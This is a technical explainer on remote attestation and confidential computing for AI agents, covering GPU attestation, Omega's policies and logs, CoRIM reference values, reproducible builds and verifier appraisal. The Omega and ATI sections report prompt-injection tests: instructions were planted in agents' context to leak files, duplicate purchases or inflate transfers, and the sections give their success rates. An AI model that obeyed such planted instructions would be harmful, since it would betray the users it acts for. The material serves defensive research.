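NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100. The GPU blocks the host from a protected region of its memory, and the driver in the confidential virtual machine encrypts the data it exchanges with the GPU. NVIDIA has published few technical details. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, therefore reconstructed the system by intercepting the communication between its parts on a server with H100s and AMD processors. According to their account, attestation works as follows:

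1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it verifies its firmware. It then combines a secret in the hardware with measurements of that firmware to derive an attestation key, and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it.
3. A verifier inside the confidential virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates, ending in its own stored copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. It asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked.
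4. The GPU returns a signed report with 64 measurement records, containing hashes of components such as firmware and configuration.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the records.

If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work. The report shows that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware. It does not identify the language model, so software in the virtual machine has to hash the weights before sending them to the GPU.

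Gu and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in the connection between the two processors. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of their metadata readable in shared memory. A hostile host could see which stage a command has reached and alter the markers that control the queue, which might repeat, reorder or drop commands. The researchers could not assess the path that ordinary GPU programs use, because NVIDIA has not published the source code. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

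The H100 has physical limits too. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory or its NVLink connections, the fast links between GPUs. NVIDIA added both kinds of encryption in the next generation, Blackwell. Encrypting the links is important for large models, which often have to be spread over several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a multi-GPU Blackwell system that encrypts both the links between GPUs and the link to the main processor.

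### Binding the two reports together

Suppose the bank asks for a report from the main processor and another from the GPU. The company runs the approved virtual machine on one server. The payment agent uses an unprotected GPU, but the company gets the GPU report from a second server that has nothing to do with payments. Both reports are authentic, and both may contain the bank's nonce, because the company can pass the same nonce to both servers.

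To prevent this, the virtual machine can challenge its own GPU, hash the GPU's report and put the hash in the report data, the field that guest software may fill. The main processor's signature then covers the hash. If the company swaps in a report from another GPU, the hash no longer matches. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) uses the corresponding field on Intel's platform to link an NVIDIA report to the processor's.

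This binding depends on the software in the virtual machine. Tampered software could insert the hash of any GPU report it was given. The verifier therefore also has to check the launch measurement to confirm that the approved software chose the report and set up the encrypted connection to the same GPU.

A relying party may never see the original reports. In the composite method that Intel recommends for its verification service, Intel checks the processor's evidence, sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA, and puts the claims about both into one signed result. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, 2026) proposes a common format for such results. The format has separate entries for the processor, the guest and each GPU. An optional claim records whether the verifier found them all bound to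 each other, with the value "true", "false" or "unknown". A bank that cares about binding has to require this claim.

The result describes the hardware only at the moment of collection. Kostal and colleagues assume that nobody adds or replaces a GPU afterwards, and that the GPUs do not share confidential data over links such as NVLink. A model split across GPUs that exchange data this way would break the second assumption.

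A genuine NVIDIA report doesn't necessarily mean that the GPU is in confidential mode, because NVIDIA's current attestation software can also check GPUs outside a confidential virtual machine. The format from Kostal and colleagues includes a claim giving the purpose of the GPU's attestation, so that a bank doesn't mistake a routine infrastructure check for evidence of protection.

### Omega: many agents in one confidential virtual machine

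*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Omega that combines most of these measurements. Protecting each agent with its own confidential virtual machine is slow and expensive, and a poor fit for a system in which agents may start other agents for a few seconds' work. In the paper's tests, one such machine took about 18 seconds to start, and AMD's technology allows only about 500 on a host.

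Omega puts many agents in a single confidential virtual machine and separates them with AMD's privilege levels. The hardware keeps a table of which levels may access each page of memory, and lower-numbered levels have more privilege.

| Level | What runs there | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Trusted monitor | Sets the memory permissions of the other levels and holds boot measurements in a virtual TPM |
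| 1 | Agent platform and orchestrator | Starts agents, controls storage, network and GPU access, enforces policy and writes the log |
| 2 | Agents and the language-model service | Work in their own memory and ask level 1 for anything outside it |

The platform also prevents the agents at level 2 from accessing each other's memory. If a malicious invoice exploits a bug in the payment agent, the attacker might gain control of that agent but still couldn't reach the policy checks or the log. This protection requires the agent and its recorder to run at different privilege levels.

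### Attesting only what has changed

Measuring the whole system again for every task would be wasteful, so Omega measures the platform once, keeps the measurements of the model and agent code, and adds new measurements for each request. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

When the machine starts, AMD's secure processor measures the monitor. The monitor starts the firmware, which starts the platform. The virtual TPM records a measurement of each, and start-up continues only if the measurements match reference values stored in the monitor. The platform then attests the GPU and sets up an encrypted channel to it.

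A new user sends Omega a nonce. Omega creates a new key pair and requests a report from AMD's processor, supplying the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of the public key. The user checks this report, the GPU's report and the virtual TPM's measurements, then uses the public key to agree on a secret with Omega. That secret encrypts the user's later requests, so the user doesn't have to repeat the exchange.

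The first time somebody uses an application, Omega measures its code, models, adapters and built-in policy, and stores the results in protected memory. Each later request contains the user's policy and a new nonce. After the task, Omega measures the user's input, the user's policy and the output. The final report combines these measurements with the stored ones and the nonce.

| What Omega attests | Time |
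|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 seconds |
| Model | 15.6 seconds |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds |

Reusing earlier measurements cuts the attestation time for a request from nearly 26 seconds to about a fifth of a second when everything else has already been measured. However, the stored hash only identifies the model file that Omega loaded, so it cannot be used to detect later changes to the model in memory.

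Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks by someone who controls the network. They proved that if a user accepts the final report, a valid Omega system produced the result and the attacker has learned neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the reports from AMD and NVIDIA hardware are sound, and that Omega connects securely to the registry from which it fetches the agents.

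### Omega's policy and log

In Omega, the payment agent can't contact a bank directly. It sends its request to the orchestrator, which checks the policy and either forwards the request or returns an error. Policies can restrict the server, the function, its arguments and the number of calls, or require the user's permission. A policy for the payment agent could allow one call to one bank's payment function, for the named supplier and up to the mandate's limit. Because the report includes a hash of the policy, an auditor can determine which rules applied. The hash doesn't show whether those rules are correct, so it wouldn't reveal a misspelled supplier name.

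The orchestrator checks an agent's messages to tools and to other agents. The agent's calls to its language model can produce a bad plan, but the plan can affect things outside the agent only through these messages.

Omega keeps an append-only log for each application. The log records when agents start and stop, the tasks they receive, their calls to models, tools and other agents, each policy decision, and when results are produced. The logger builds the entries in protected memory and uses a format that reveals later changes. The user receives the relevant part of the log with the result, and can use the attestation reports to confirm that the log came from a genuine Omega system.

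Omega adds protection for an agent's long-term memory against a host that restores an old copy. It encrypts every memory entry and adds a number from a trusted counter that can only go up. If the host puts Monday's memory back on Thursday, Omega can detect the change from the numbers. Someone can still corrupt the memory by persuading the agent to save a false statement about a supplier, since Omega would encrypt and number that entry like any other.

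### What the tests of Omega found

Bodea and colleagues tested the speed and policy checks of a prototype on a server with two 96-core AMD processors and one H100 GPU. The prototype did not yet include the verified start-up sequence or the separation by privilege level that is supposed to protect the log from a compromised agent, so they did not test that protection. By timing switches between privilege levels, they estimated that the separation would add no more than 0.03% to a task's duration.

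The speed tests compared Omega with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. New agents started 181 times faster in Omega, in about a tenth of a second, and a group of agents used less than a tenth of the memory. On tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use realistic websites, each turn took 5% to 20% less time. Omega's turns took 36% longer on average than those in ordinary containers, which offer no protection from the host. These times exclude calculating measurements.

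For the policy tests, the researchers planted malicious instructions in the agents' context to leak private files, buy an item twice, open forbidden files, use privileged tools or add 1,000 to the amount of a transfer. Without a policy, these attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts with OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B. With a policy, none succeeded, although blocking the altered transfers depended on a user refusing to confirm them. The researchers wrote a policy for each kind of attack, so the tests show that Omega enforces a suitable policy, but not that users will think to write one.

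Blocking an attack does not always get the original job done. The researchers also measured how often the agents made the correct tool call:

| Model | No attack | Attack without policy | Attack with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The error messages helped some agents recover, but the smallest model still failed nearly three-quarters of the time. An auditor could find no flaws in the log of blocked requests even though a supplier had not been paid.

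Omega's threat model assumes that the attacker controls the host's software, storage and network. It excludes physical attacks, denial of service and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use. Excluding physical attacks is a problem if the audited company hosts the server, as it is with SEV-SNP itself. The model also assumes that a component keeps behaving according to its measurement after Omega accepts it.

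### Comparing configurations without signed evidence

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, check some of the same parts much more simply. They simulated eight organisations whose agents send requests to each other, and placed a checking program in front of the agents. Before an agent's model runs, the program compares the model with the approved one, one tool's module and function names with the approved names, and a hash of the system prompt with the stored value.

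The experiments used five models, five wordings of each attack and three repetitions. The share of attacks stopped rose as follows when the researchers switched on these comparisons:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altering the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The first row is a good argument for measuring the model, because the substitute did its job and nothing in its behavior revealed the swap. The comparisons did not help against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, because the model, tool and prompt were all still the approved ones. ATI stopped 52% of those attacks with or without the comparisons.

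The perfect scores show that a direct comparison detects a difference when the program receives accurate values. The simulation ran in one process, without signed reports or hardware measurements. Nguyen and Husain explain that a signature would have added nothing, since no separate, untrusted party produced the values. An attacker who controlled the process could have changed the comparison. Checking a tool by name would also miss altered code that kept the old name.

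The researchers released a separate software package in which the calling agent's host signs a report about the model, tools and prompt, using the token format from the previous section. The results above do not come from this package. The package lets a bank check another company's agent, but that company's own host produces the report, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify it. They suggest a TPM or TEE as a remedy but have not built either into the package.

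ATI's log depends on the company in the same way. It is a signed chain of hashes, and in the researchers' test it did not reveal that entries had been deleted from the end. Anyone with the organisation's signing key could also write a complete alternative log.

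## Where reference values and endorsements come from

Suppose a verifier receives evidence from the payment agent's machine, with a valid signature and the right nonce. The measurement in the evidence is a string of 96 hexadecimal characters. The verifier can check whether this string equals another one, but as Asad and colleagues point out, a measurement identifies software without showing what it does. AMD's secure processor signs the measurement of a backdoored image in the same way as any other.

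Somebody therefore has to supply a reference value, which identifies the software the string belongs to. Somebody also has to read or test the code to judge whether that software is fit to make payments, and this work is wasted if the code they review is not the code the string identifies.

### From source code to the verifier

Take version 2.5 of the payment agent's runtime. Its reference value reaches the verifier in six steps:

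1. The publisher builds the release. Compilers and packaging tools turn the source code into the files from which the virtual machine starts.
2. The publisher calculates the measurement that these files should produce.
3. The publisher puts the result in a manifest, with the name of the software, and signs it.
4. The publisher posts the manifest where verifiers can find it, for example next to the release itself.
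5. The verifier downloads the manifest and checks the signature against a publisher's key that its owner has decided to accept. It can then compare the value with evidence.
6. When version 2.6 comes out, the publisher issues another manifest, and the verifier's owner decides how long to go on accepting 2.5.

For AMD machines, a tool called sev-snp-measure does the calculation in the second step. It needs the guest's start-up files and the number of virtual processors. The number matters because the digest covers the starting register values of every virtual processor. The same release therefore has different expected digests on machines with four and eight virtual processors, and the publisher has to issue both.

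The launch digest doesn't cover what the guest loads from disk after it starts. If the payment runtime is on that disk, the publisher needs another way to cover it, such as Linux's dm-verity feature, which checks each block of the disk against a hash for the whole disk. If the measured start-up files fix that hash, any change to the runtime on the disk makes the check fail.

### CoRIM, a common format for manifests

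Chip makers, firmware suppliers and software publishers each know the right values for their own part of a machine. If each used a different format, a verifier would need separate software for each supplier. The IETF draft *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a shared format, CoRIM, for reference values and endorsements.

A CoRIM is a compact binary file that contains one or more "tags", each describing a hardware, firmware or software component. Here is an invented example for the payment runtime, translated into words:

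| Entry | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest identifier | payment-runtime-2.5 | Distinguishes this manifest from the publisher's others |
| Profile | A web address | Identifies the rules for reading the values on this platform |
| Validity | 3 March to 3 September | Limits how long the contents apply |
| Tag identifier and version | runtime-2.5-snp, version 0 | Lets the publisher issue corrections |
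| Environment | Vendor "Example Runtime Ltd", model "payment runtime" | Identifies the part of the machine that the values describe |
| Digest | SHA-384, 7d1c…e90b | Gives the expected measurement |
| Debug mode | False | Gives the expected setting |
| Signer | Example Runtime Ltd | Identifies who stands behind the values |

The environment, digest and debug setting together form a reference value, which specifies the state that part of the machine should be in. If the runtime has a second acceptable digest for the machine with eight virtual processors, the publisher adds a separate entry. A verifier that does not recognise the profile has to reject the whole manifest, because it might misread the values.

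CoRIM has two ways to fix mistakes. A publisher who left out a digest can reissue the same tag with a higher version number, which does not imply that the software changed. A publisher who issued a wrong digest can mark a new tag as replacing the old one, which verifiers must then disregard. When software is upgraded from version 2.4, the digest for 2.4 is still correct. For this case, CoRIM has a third kind of tag that lists which other tags are currently active, so that a verifier can drop 2.4 without treating it as an error.

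CoRIM is well behind schedule. An older working group page, *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, gives March 2024 as the target for submitting it for publication. The draft entered last call on 27 October 2025 and was still in last call when its editors posted revision 12 on 1 November 2026. Michael Richardson, who is guiding the draft towards publication, assessed it in the document history of revision 10, *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Richardson found it well designed and needed, but long and complex, and noted that nearly everyone who had implemented it was one of its authors.

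The group's charter covers formats for reference values but not for the policies that verifiers apply to them. Two verifiers can therefore load the same manifest and reach different results for the same machine.

### Reproducible builds

A signature on a manifest shows who issued the digest. A publisher can still post clean source code and sign the digest of a doctored build, and may not know that the build was doctored. In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of the software company SolarWinds and added their own code to its updates, while the source code stayed clean.

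The most direct check is to repeat the build. Somebody outside the company compiles the published source, calculates the launch digest from the result and compares it with the publisher's. This works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and settings always produce the same bytes. Ordinary builds often aren't reproducible, because a compiler may insert the time of the build or the name of the folder it ran in, and an archiving tool may store files in whatever order the disk returns them. These differences don't affect what the program does, but they change its hash.

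*They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this check works in practice, using 115 TEE applications from a public list of open-source projects and from the Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces. Of these, 88 lacked published source code, something published to compare a rebuild with, or both. The researchers tried to rebuild the other 27 and matched the measurement for ten, seven using only public documentation and three with private help from the developers.

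More than a quarter of the 115 were academic prototypes, and none of those was reproducible. Among the other 84, the success rate was 12%, and it depended on how the developers built their software:

| Main build method | Projects | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that fix every dependency, such as Nix, Bazel and Yocto | 7 | 42.9% |
| Prebuilt Docker images | 9 | 22.2% |
| Docker build files | 11 | 18.2% |
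| Not specified | 57 | 5.3% |

The top figure represents only three successes out of seven, but the overall difference between the methods was statistically significant, unlike the difference between AMD's and Intel's platforms.

Wilde and colleagues could reproduce the enclaves of some services that people already use, but not others. They reproduced one belonging to the messaging service Signal without any help. They could not match the Intel version of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, which Azure uses for its confidential ledger, until the developers gave them the folder path from the build server. The older version of Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private contracts, cannot be reproduced by design, because its developers sign the enclave with a key they keep secret. Its users can read the source but must trust the developers that the enclave contains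 it. The newer AMD version matched. On Intel TDX, the launch measurement and one of the four run-time registers matched, but the other three did not, for reasons the researchers could not establish.

Most of these obstacles are fixable, often by writing better instructions, but developers rarely treat them as urgent. Ten of the twelve developers the researchers interviewed said that their projects did not prioritise or consider reproducibility. Large projects can achieve it, but slowly. The Linux distribution Debian took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image.

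Only one competent outsider has to repeat the build for each release, provided that person publishes the result and others trust it. A machine can also repeat the build itself, which helps when two agents have to check each other. They cannot simply store each other's hashes, because adding the second agent's hash to the first agent's software changes the first agent's hash. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) proposes that each machine reconstruct the other's source code at run time, build it and measure the result. In the version for AWS Nitro Enclaves, this replaces a "measurement notary", a third party that would otherwise supply the reference values.

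A matching rebuild shows that two builds gave the same output, but Muto and Suzaki (2026) point out in *Attestable Build Chain* that it does not show what ran during either build. If the publisher and the outside checker used the same compromised compiler, their builds could contain the same backdoor and still match.

### Builds inside a TEE

Another approach is to run the build itself in a TEE and keep the evidence. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, designed a system that works as follows:

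1. A publicly available machine image starts inside a TEE.
2. Software in the image downloads the source code and records its hash before anything else happens.
3. The build runs in a sandbox, a restricted area inside the virtual machine.
4. The software outside the sandbox records the hash of the finished program.
5. The TEE's hardware signs a report covering the image, the source hash and the program hash.

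A recipient checks the report in moments instead of repeating the build. The project's tools do not have to be deterministic, so the system could build Clang, a large and widely used compiler, without changing its source or build scripts. The TEE added 42 seconds of start-up time, and builds took about 14% longer, or up to 68% longer with stricter sandboxes.

The sandbox is needed because a build runs the project's own scripts. In the payment case, the audited company may have written those scripts, and a hostile company could use them to try to alter the hashes that the observing software records. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a similar system from Confidential.ai that runs each build in a fresh confidential virtual machine. This keeps out the host and other customers, but the system has no inner sandbox yet, and restrictions on the build process inside the virtual machine are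 still planned.

Kettle produces a more detailed record. Before the build, it hashes the source, each dependency and the build tools. Afterwards, it writes a provenance document, which lists these inputs along with the hashes of the finished files, and asks the processor for a report with

**report data = SHA-256(provenance document) || nonce**

The processor's signature then covers the document, so no separate signing key is needed. A verifier checks the report's signature, nonce and launch measurement. It also checks that the document matches the hash in the report data and that the program it received matches the hash in the document.

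The launch measurement in that report is of the build machine, so the verifier also needs a reference value for that machine. Arko and Asad end this regress by making Kettle itself reproducible, so anyone can rebuild its image from public source and confirm the measurement. Once somebody has done this for one release of Kettle, verifiers can rely on that release to attest the builds of any number of projects whose own builds aren't reproducible.

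Hugenroth and colleagues also propose combining both methods. A reproducible project can run the same build in TEEs from different manufacturers. When all the outputs match, a user needs only one of the manufacturers to be trustworthy and doesn't have to know which one.

A build inside a TEE also helps when the source code is secret, as the payment company's may be. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the builder signs a report over three values:

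**d = (hash of source, hash of build settings, measurement of the finished program)**

The builder publishes d and the report, while the source and the program remain private. An auditor who has read the source under a confidentiality agreement can hash it and check that the hash appears in d. If it does, the third value is the reference value for exactly the code the auditor read. For this to work, the builder's own program must be public so that others can check what it does.

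*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) explores another approach, which uses mathematical proofs instead of trusted hardware to show that a particular compiler produced a given program from a given source. A recipient can check such a proof without repeating the compilation.

### Build records and public logs

Many publishers' build systems already write provenance documents in a standard format called SLSA, which Kettle also uses. When an ordinary build server signs such a document, the signature shows that the server issued it. The intruders at SolarWinds controlled the build server, so they could presumably have obtained an accurate-looking document for their doctored update.

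A publisher can also enter every release in a transparency log, an append-only public record. Hugenroth and colleagues do this with the reports from their builds. A log entry doesn't show that a release is safe, but it makes a special version for one customer or machine much harder to hide. If the auditor's verifier accepts only digests that are in the log, the payment company has to record any doctored runtime there before using it, though someone still has to check the log and ask about the extra entry.

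| Basis for accepting a digest | What an outsider can establish | Who has to be trusted | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's signature | Who issued the digest | The publisher | Any build will pass |
| Provenance from an ordinary build server | What the server recorded | Whoever controls the server | An intruder on the server can falsify it |
| Reproducible build | That the source leads to the digest | The outsider's own tools and machine | Needs access to the source and much engineering |
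| Build inside a TEE | That a known builder turned the source into the program | The hardware maker and the builder's software | Slower builds, and a builder that needs checking too |
| Public log | That a release is visible to everyone | The log's operator and the people who read it | Shows nothing about the contents |

None of these methods shows that the source code is harmless. If the source contains a backdoor, a build in a TEE will reproduce it and correctly record which version of the source it came from.

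### What endorsements add

A reference value describes a state that the machine may be in, and it has an effect only if the evidence matches. An endorsement adds information that is not in the evidence, such as test results for a chip. The most important endorsement for the payment agent is AMD's certificate for the key that signs the reports, because a machine cannot prove on its own that its key is genuine.

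AMD can revoke a certificate before it expires. Its key service publishes a revocation list alongside the certificates, and a verifier that never downloads the list will keep accepting revoked keys. Revocation suits a problem with a particular key. A firmware flaw affects every chip running the same version, so the verifier requires a minimum version instead. It has to enforce that minimum through its own policy, because the certificate for an old version can remain valid for years.

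CoRIM has a field in which an endorser can publish the minimum security version number for a component. A lower version counts as unsafe for normal use. Versions between the minimum and the newest are still acceptable, since not every fix is critical.

AMD packs the version numbers of several components into one field, and a verifier has to read that field according to the processor's generation. The field covers four components on Milan and Genoa processors and five on newer ones. Software that assumes the old layout on a newer processor could compare the wrong parts of the field and accept outdated firmware.

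Manufacturers announce flaws in advisories written for people, so someone has to turn each advisory into a rule the verifier can apply. A CoRIM can express such a rule as a series of conditions. For example, if the evidence shows version 1.0 of a component, the verifier adds a claim naming the known vulnerability, and if it shows version 2.0, the verifier adds a claim that there is none. The payment service can then refuse large payments from machines with that vulnerability.

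A firmware version number doesn't always show whether a protection is active. For example, after researchers found attacks that make two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, AMD responded with firmware that checks for this when the server starts. The attestation report shows whether the check finished. Asad and colleagues recommend that verifiers examine such fields along with the version.

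### An update with two valid versions

A company with many machines can't update them all at once, so a verifier has to accept both old and new values for a while. Suppose the payment company upgrades its runtime from 2.4 to 2.5 and its AMD firmware from security version 11 to 12 (simplified here to a single number).

| Date | What happens | Runtimes the verifier accepts | Lowest signing-key version it accepts |
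|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | All machines have runtime 2.4 and firmware 11 | 2.4 | 11 |
| 3 March | The publisher signs the manifest for 2.5 | 2.4 and 2.5 | 11 |
| 4 to 13 March | The company upgrades a few machines each day | 2.4 and 2.5 | 11 |
| 14 March | Every machine has the new runtime and signs with the version 12 key | 2.5 | 12 |

If the verifier had dropped 2.4 on 3 March, every payment would have failed until the first upgrade. If it had loaded the manifest for 2.5 late, the upgraded machines would have failed attestation.

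After a firmware update, a machine can go on signing with the previous version's key for a while. On 6 March, the report from a machine that received new firmware without restarting the agent's guest might contain these versions:

| Field | Version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 11 | Firmware when the guest started |
| Current | 12 | Firmware running now |
| Reported | 11 | Version behind the signing key |
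| Committed | 11 | Oldest version to which the host can return |

A verifier that required a reported version of 12 would reject this machine even though its firmware is up to date. But checking only the current version would be a mistake, because an attacker who has stolen a version 11 key can forge a report that gives the current version as 12. The new firmware protects the company's machines, but the verifier remains vulnerable to these forged reports until it requires a key from version 12.

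After the upgrade, the company can quietly reinstall the old firmware as long as the committed version is still 11. Raising the committed version to 12 makes the hardware reject the old firmware. A verifier that requires a version 12 key would also detect the reinstallation.

The length of the overlap should depend on the reason for the upgrade. Ten days is reasonable for a new feature. If version 2.4 has a bug that attackers are already using, each extra day lets them send payments from machines that pass attestation, and it may be better to stop payments until the upgrade is complete.

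An auditor who in September examines a payment made on 10 March will find that version 2.4 is no longer on the verifier's list, even though the payment was acceptable under the rules at the time. The verifier's owner therefore has to keep old reference values, with the dates on which the verifier started and stopped accepting them. The auditor also needs to know why a value was removed, because a digest that the publisher withdrew as an error casts doubt on every payment that depended on it, while one that the publisher retired after an upgrade still identifies approved software.

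### When the operator supplies its own values

According to slides from a talk at FOSDEM (2024), an open-source software conference, the conflict of interest means that without reproducible builds, any software vendor the verifier trusts can mount an attack by delivering the reference value of a malicious program. The verifier will find that the value is authentic and that the evidence matches it. Building everything from source oneself doesn't solve the problem for anyone else, because others then have to trust the builder as their vendor.

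The payment company has an obvious motive to falsify entries, and if it wrote the runtime, it is also the natural source of the reference value. It can sign the digest of a version that writes false entries, and every cryptographic check will pass. AMD's identity block, in which a guest's owner signs the expected digest, can make this easier to overlook. The attestation report includes a hash of the owner's key, so a verifier can accept anything a listed owner has signed instead of tracking the digest of each release. Asad and colleagues present this as a way to reduce the verifier's work. But if the listed key belongs to the company under audit, that company can approve a doctored runtime without publishing a digest.

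An independent provider, such as an audit firm, could calculate and sign the values instead. It would need:

- the source code, the exact version of every dependency and the full build instructions, or a report from a build inside a TEE if the source has to stay on the company's premises;
- everything else that affects the launch digest, from the start-up firmware to the number of virtual processors;
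- the model files, adapters, prompt templates and policies that software in the guest measures later;
- notice of each release before the company installs it, so that an unfamiliar digest is a warning sign and not a routine delay.

Reference values for prompt templates are likely to be the hardest to obtain. An outsider can get the hash of a published model from its developer, but only the provider knows what its system prompt is supposed to be. The provider would have to keep a copy of each approved prompt so that an auditor can later read the text that was hashed.

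CoRIM allows several organisations to sign the same manifest. The company has to sign as the manifest's creator, and the audit firm can add its own signature after repeating the calculation. The payment service can then set its verifier to accept only manifests with both signatures. This protects against a company that substitutes a different build. But if the firm repeats the build without reading the code, it will also sign a runtime whose published source writes the mandate's reference into every log entry, whether or not the agent has checked the mandate.

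## How a verifier appraises evidence and checks that it is current

Suppose that on 20 March, a few days after the company finished upgrading its machines, the payment agent asks a payment service to pay a supplier. The service sends a nonce and forwards the returned evidence to its verifier. By then the verifier's policy accepts only version 2.5 of the runtime and only reports signed with a key for firmware version 12 or later.

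### The appraisal in order

| Step | What the verifier does | Deception it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Certificates | Follows the chain from the signing key to its own copy of AMD's root, and checks that AMD has revoked none of the certificates | The company signs a report with a key it made itself, or with one that AMD has withdrawn |
| 2. Signature | Checks that the certified key signed this exact report | The company edits the measurement in a genuine report |
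| 3. Freshness | Looks for the nonce in the report | The company sends a report it saved before changing the runtime |
| 4. Event log | Replays the log and compares the outcome with the signed register value | The company removes a program from the list of what started |
| 5. Reference values | Compares each measurement with the approved ones | The company runs a doctored runtime on genuine hardware |
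| 6. Firmware and debug rules | Checks versions and security settings | The company reinstalls firmware with a known flaw, or lets the host read the guest's memory |
| 7. Result | Signs a verdict that includes an expiry time | Somebody changes the verdict on its way to the payment service, or uses it long afterwards |

The verifier checks the signature early because anyone can type the right nonce and an approved measurement into a file, so the rest of the report can't be trusted without it. The verifier must first read the chip identifier and the firmware versions to find the right certificate. A false identifier would not help the company, because the certificate it leads to will not match the signature.

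The verifier checks for revocation against a list it downloads from AMD. If the download fails, the verifier can use an older copy or refuse the evidence. If it skips the check instead, an attacker can avoid revocation by blocking the download.

An SEV-SNP launch digest needs no event log, so the fourth step applies only if something else on the machine keeps one, such as a virtual TPM in the guest. If a virtual TPM keeps the log, the verifier must also confirm that the TPM's key belongs to the guest that AMD's processor measured.

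For the fifth and sixth steps, Birkholz and colleagues give four kinds of test that a policy can contain, all of which are useful here. The debug setting must equal "off", the firmware version must fall within a permitted range, and the measurement must belong to an approved set. Some values must also agree with others in the same evidence. For example, the hash of the GPU's report must match the one in the main processor's report.

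A missing step may go unnoticed because genuine evidence passes with or without it. The next section describes an experiment with the open-source verifier Veraison in which the nonce check was missing.

### Three machines on the same day

Here is how the appraisal goes for an approved machine, one with an altered image and one that missed the firmware upgrade:

| Check | Approved image | Altered image | Outdated firmware |
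|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | Valid | Valid | Valid, for a version 11 key |
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce | Matches | Matches | Matches |
| Event log, if any | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Measurement | 7d1c…e90b, runtime 2.5 | 3fa8…02c6, not on the list | 7d1c…e90b, runtime 2.5 |
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 11, below the minimum |
| Debugging | Off | Off | Off |

The altered image fails only the comparison with the verifier's list of approved values, because AMD's processor has measured it correctly and signed the true result. The verifier also cannot distinguish an altered runtime from a legitimate release whose manifest has not arrived yet.

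The approved measurement is weaker evidence when the firmware is outdated, because an attacker with a stolen version 11 key could have written "7d1c…e90b" into the report without running version 2.5. The payment service should therefore not accept the software finding while ignoring the firmware finding. An attacker who steals a key for the current version can forge evidence that passes all seven steps. A later section examines this attack.

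### The trustworthiness vector

A payment service may deal with agents on AMD, Intel and Arm machines. Writing a separate policy for every platform's version numbers and settings would be a burden, so verifiers need a common way to state their findings. *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2023), which engineers usually call AR4SI, proposes one.

The verifier assigns a number from −128 to 127 to each of a few aspects of the machine, such as its hardware, its executable software and its configuration. Together these numbers form a trustworthiness vector. Each number belongs to one of four tiers:

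| Tier | Meaning | Standard values | Values that a verifier can define for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The verifier asserts nothing | −1, 0 and 1 | – |
| Affirming | The verifier supports this aspect | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 |
| Warning | The verifier sees a reason for caution | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 |
| Contraindicated | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 |

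The number within a tier gives the reason. A service that does not need the reason can use the tier alone. If several findings apply to one aspect, the verifier reports a value from the worst tier, so that a minor problem is not reported in place of a serious one.

In the "None" tier, a 0 means that the evidence was insufficient, a 1 that it contained something the verifier could not evaluate, and a −1 that the verifier malfunctioned. Voit and colleagues want a 0 to have the same effect as a missing entry. If the payment service's policy refuses only machines with a "contraindicated" entry, it will accept a machine about which the verifier has concluded nothing. A policy that lists the aspects that must be "affirming" is safer.

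For the three machines, a strict verifier might produce these vectors:

| Aspect | Approved image | Altered image | Outdated firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and firmware | Affirming | Affirming | Warning |
| Executable software | Affirming | Contraindicated | Affirming |
| Configuration | Affirming | Affirming | Affirming |

The verifier's owner decides how severe a finding is. For example, an owner might treat an unfamiliar runtime as only a warning, because it could be a new release.

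The EAT Attestation Result (EAR), another IETF draft format, puts such a vector into a signed token. The token identifies the verifier and the time of issue, and contains a separate entry for each part of the machine. Each entry has an overall status, which can be no better than the worst tier in its vector. The altered image would therefore have the status "contraindicated" even though the hardware is genuine. Kostal and colleagues' format for Intel machines, which has entries for the processor, guest and GPUs, builds on EAR.

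An EAR token can also identify the policy that the verifier applied. The auditor needs this identifier because an "affirming" result is much weaker evidence under a policy that allows debugging than under one that forbids it.

### Nonces, timestamps and epochs

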